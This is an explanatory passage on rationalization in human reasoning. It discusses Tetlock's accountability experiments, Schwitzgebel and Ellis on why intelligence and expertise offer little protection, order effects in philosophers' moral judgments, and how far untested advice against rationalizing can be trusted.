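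People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view without much thought, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they said. Tetlock showed the importance of timing in a 1983 experiment in which people read the evidence from a murder case. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict didn't make this mistake, but those who found out only afterwards did.

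Tom's sister is therefore unlikely to be much help. He knows what she thinks about his drinking and has already told her it is under control, so her questions may mainly give him practice in answering them. A doctor whose opinion he couldn't guess might help more, particularly if Tom knew in January that he would have to describe how he had counted his evenings.

Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can do harm. People who are held accountable sometimes give irrelevant details more weight because they are trying to take everything into account. Accountability helps when people would otherwise be careless, but extra effort won't correct a mistake if they don't know a better method.

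### Intelligence, expertise and vigilance

Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that clever people and experts have little protection against rationalizing. Such people may spot more bad arguments, but they can also invent more plausible ones. An ethicist who wanted to steal a library book could probably find an excuse in half a dozen moral theories. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, which found that people's tendency to favour their own side is largely independent of intelligence. They admit the evidence is limited, and they rely partly on Kahan's work, which Tappin and colleagues have since challenged.

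Some of the most direct evidence on expertise comes from studies of professional philosophers that Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published in 2012 and 2015. They presented moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should make no difference to what is right, but it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also influenced the general principles the philosophers then endorsed, which tended to fit those judgments. The philosophers were rationalizing even though they had no apparent reason to prefer one answer to another.

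In the 2015 study, some participants had to pause and were encouraged to think about different versions of the dilemma before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it did no better. These experiments used short, invented cases with no agreed answer, so expertise may still help where mistakes soon become obvious, as in cooking or electrical work.

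Another study, by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), compared ethicists' moral opinions with their behaviour. The two matched no more closely than other professors' did, although a closer match would be expected if ethicists acted on what they had discovered or adjusted their opinions to excuse what they did. Schwitzgebel and Ellis infer that all the groups rationalized at about the same rate. Another possible explanation is that people failed to live up to their principles and admitted it.

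Vigilance has a further weakness. Because of the bias blind spot, someone who checks her own thinking may only become more confident that she is being objective. Schwitzgebel and Ellis see more promise in hearing counterarguments and making concrete predictions that could turn out wrong. Both bring in something the person doesn't control.

### Advice without a direct test

Much of the other advice on rationalizing rests on argument or on people's accounts of their own lives. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests that help explain what rationalization is, but they report no experiment in which people who used the tests rationalized less. Brienne's habit of attending to every small feeling of confusion is supported by one person's experience. One could also ask whether someone with the opposite wish would accept a change of standard. This resembles considering the opposite,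 but Lord and colleagues had students imagine a different result rather than a different wish.

The same caution applies to writing down a personal standard, as the student could have done on Monday. The nearest evidence comes from hiring, where people who fixed their criteria in advance didn't discriminate, and from scientific plans that others could check. If the student keeps her note to herself, nobody else will know when she changes it. Scientists often depart even from published plans, so she would do better to send the note to her supervisor.
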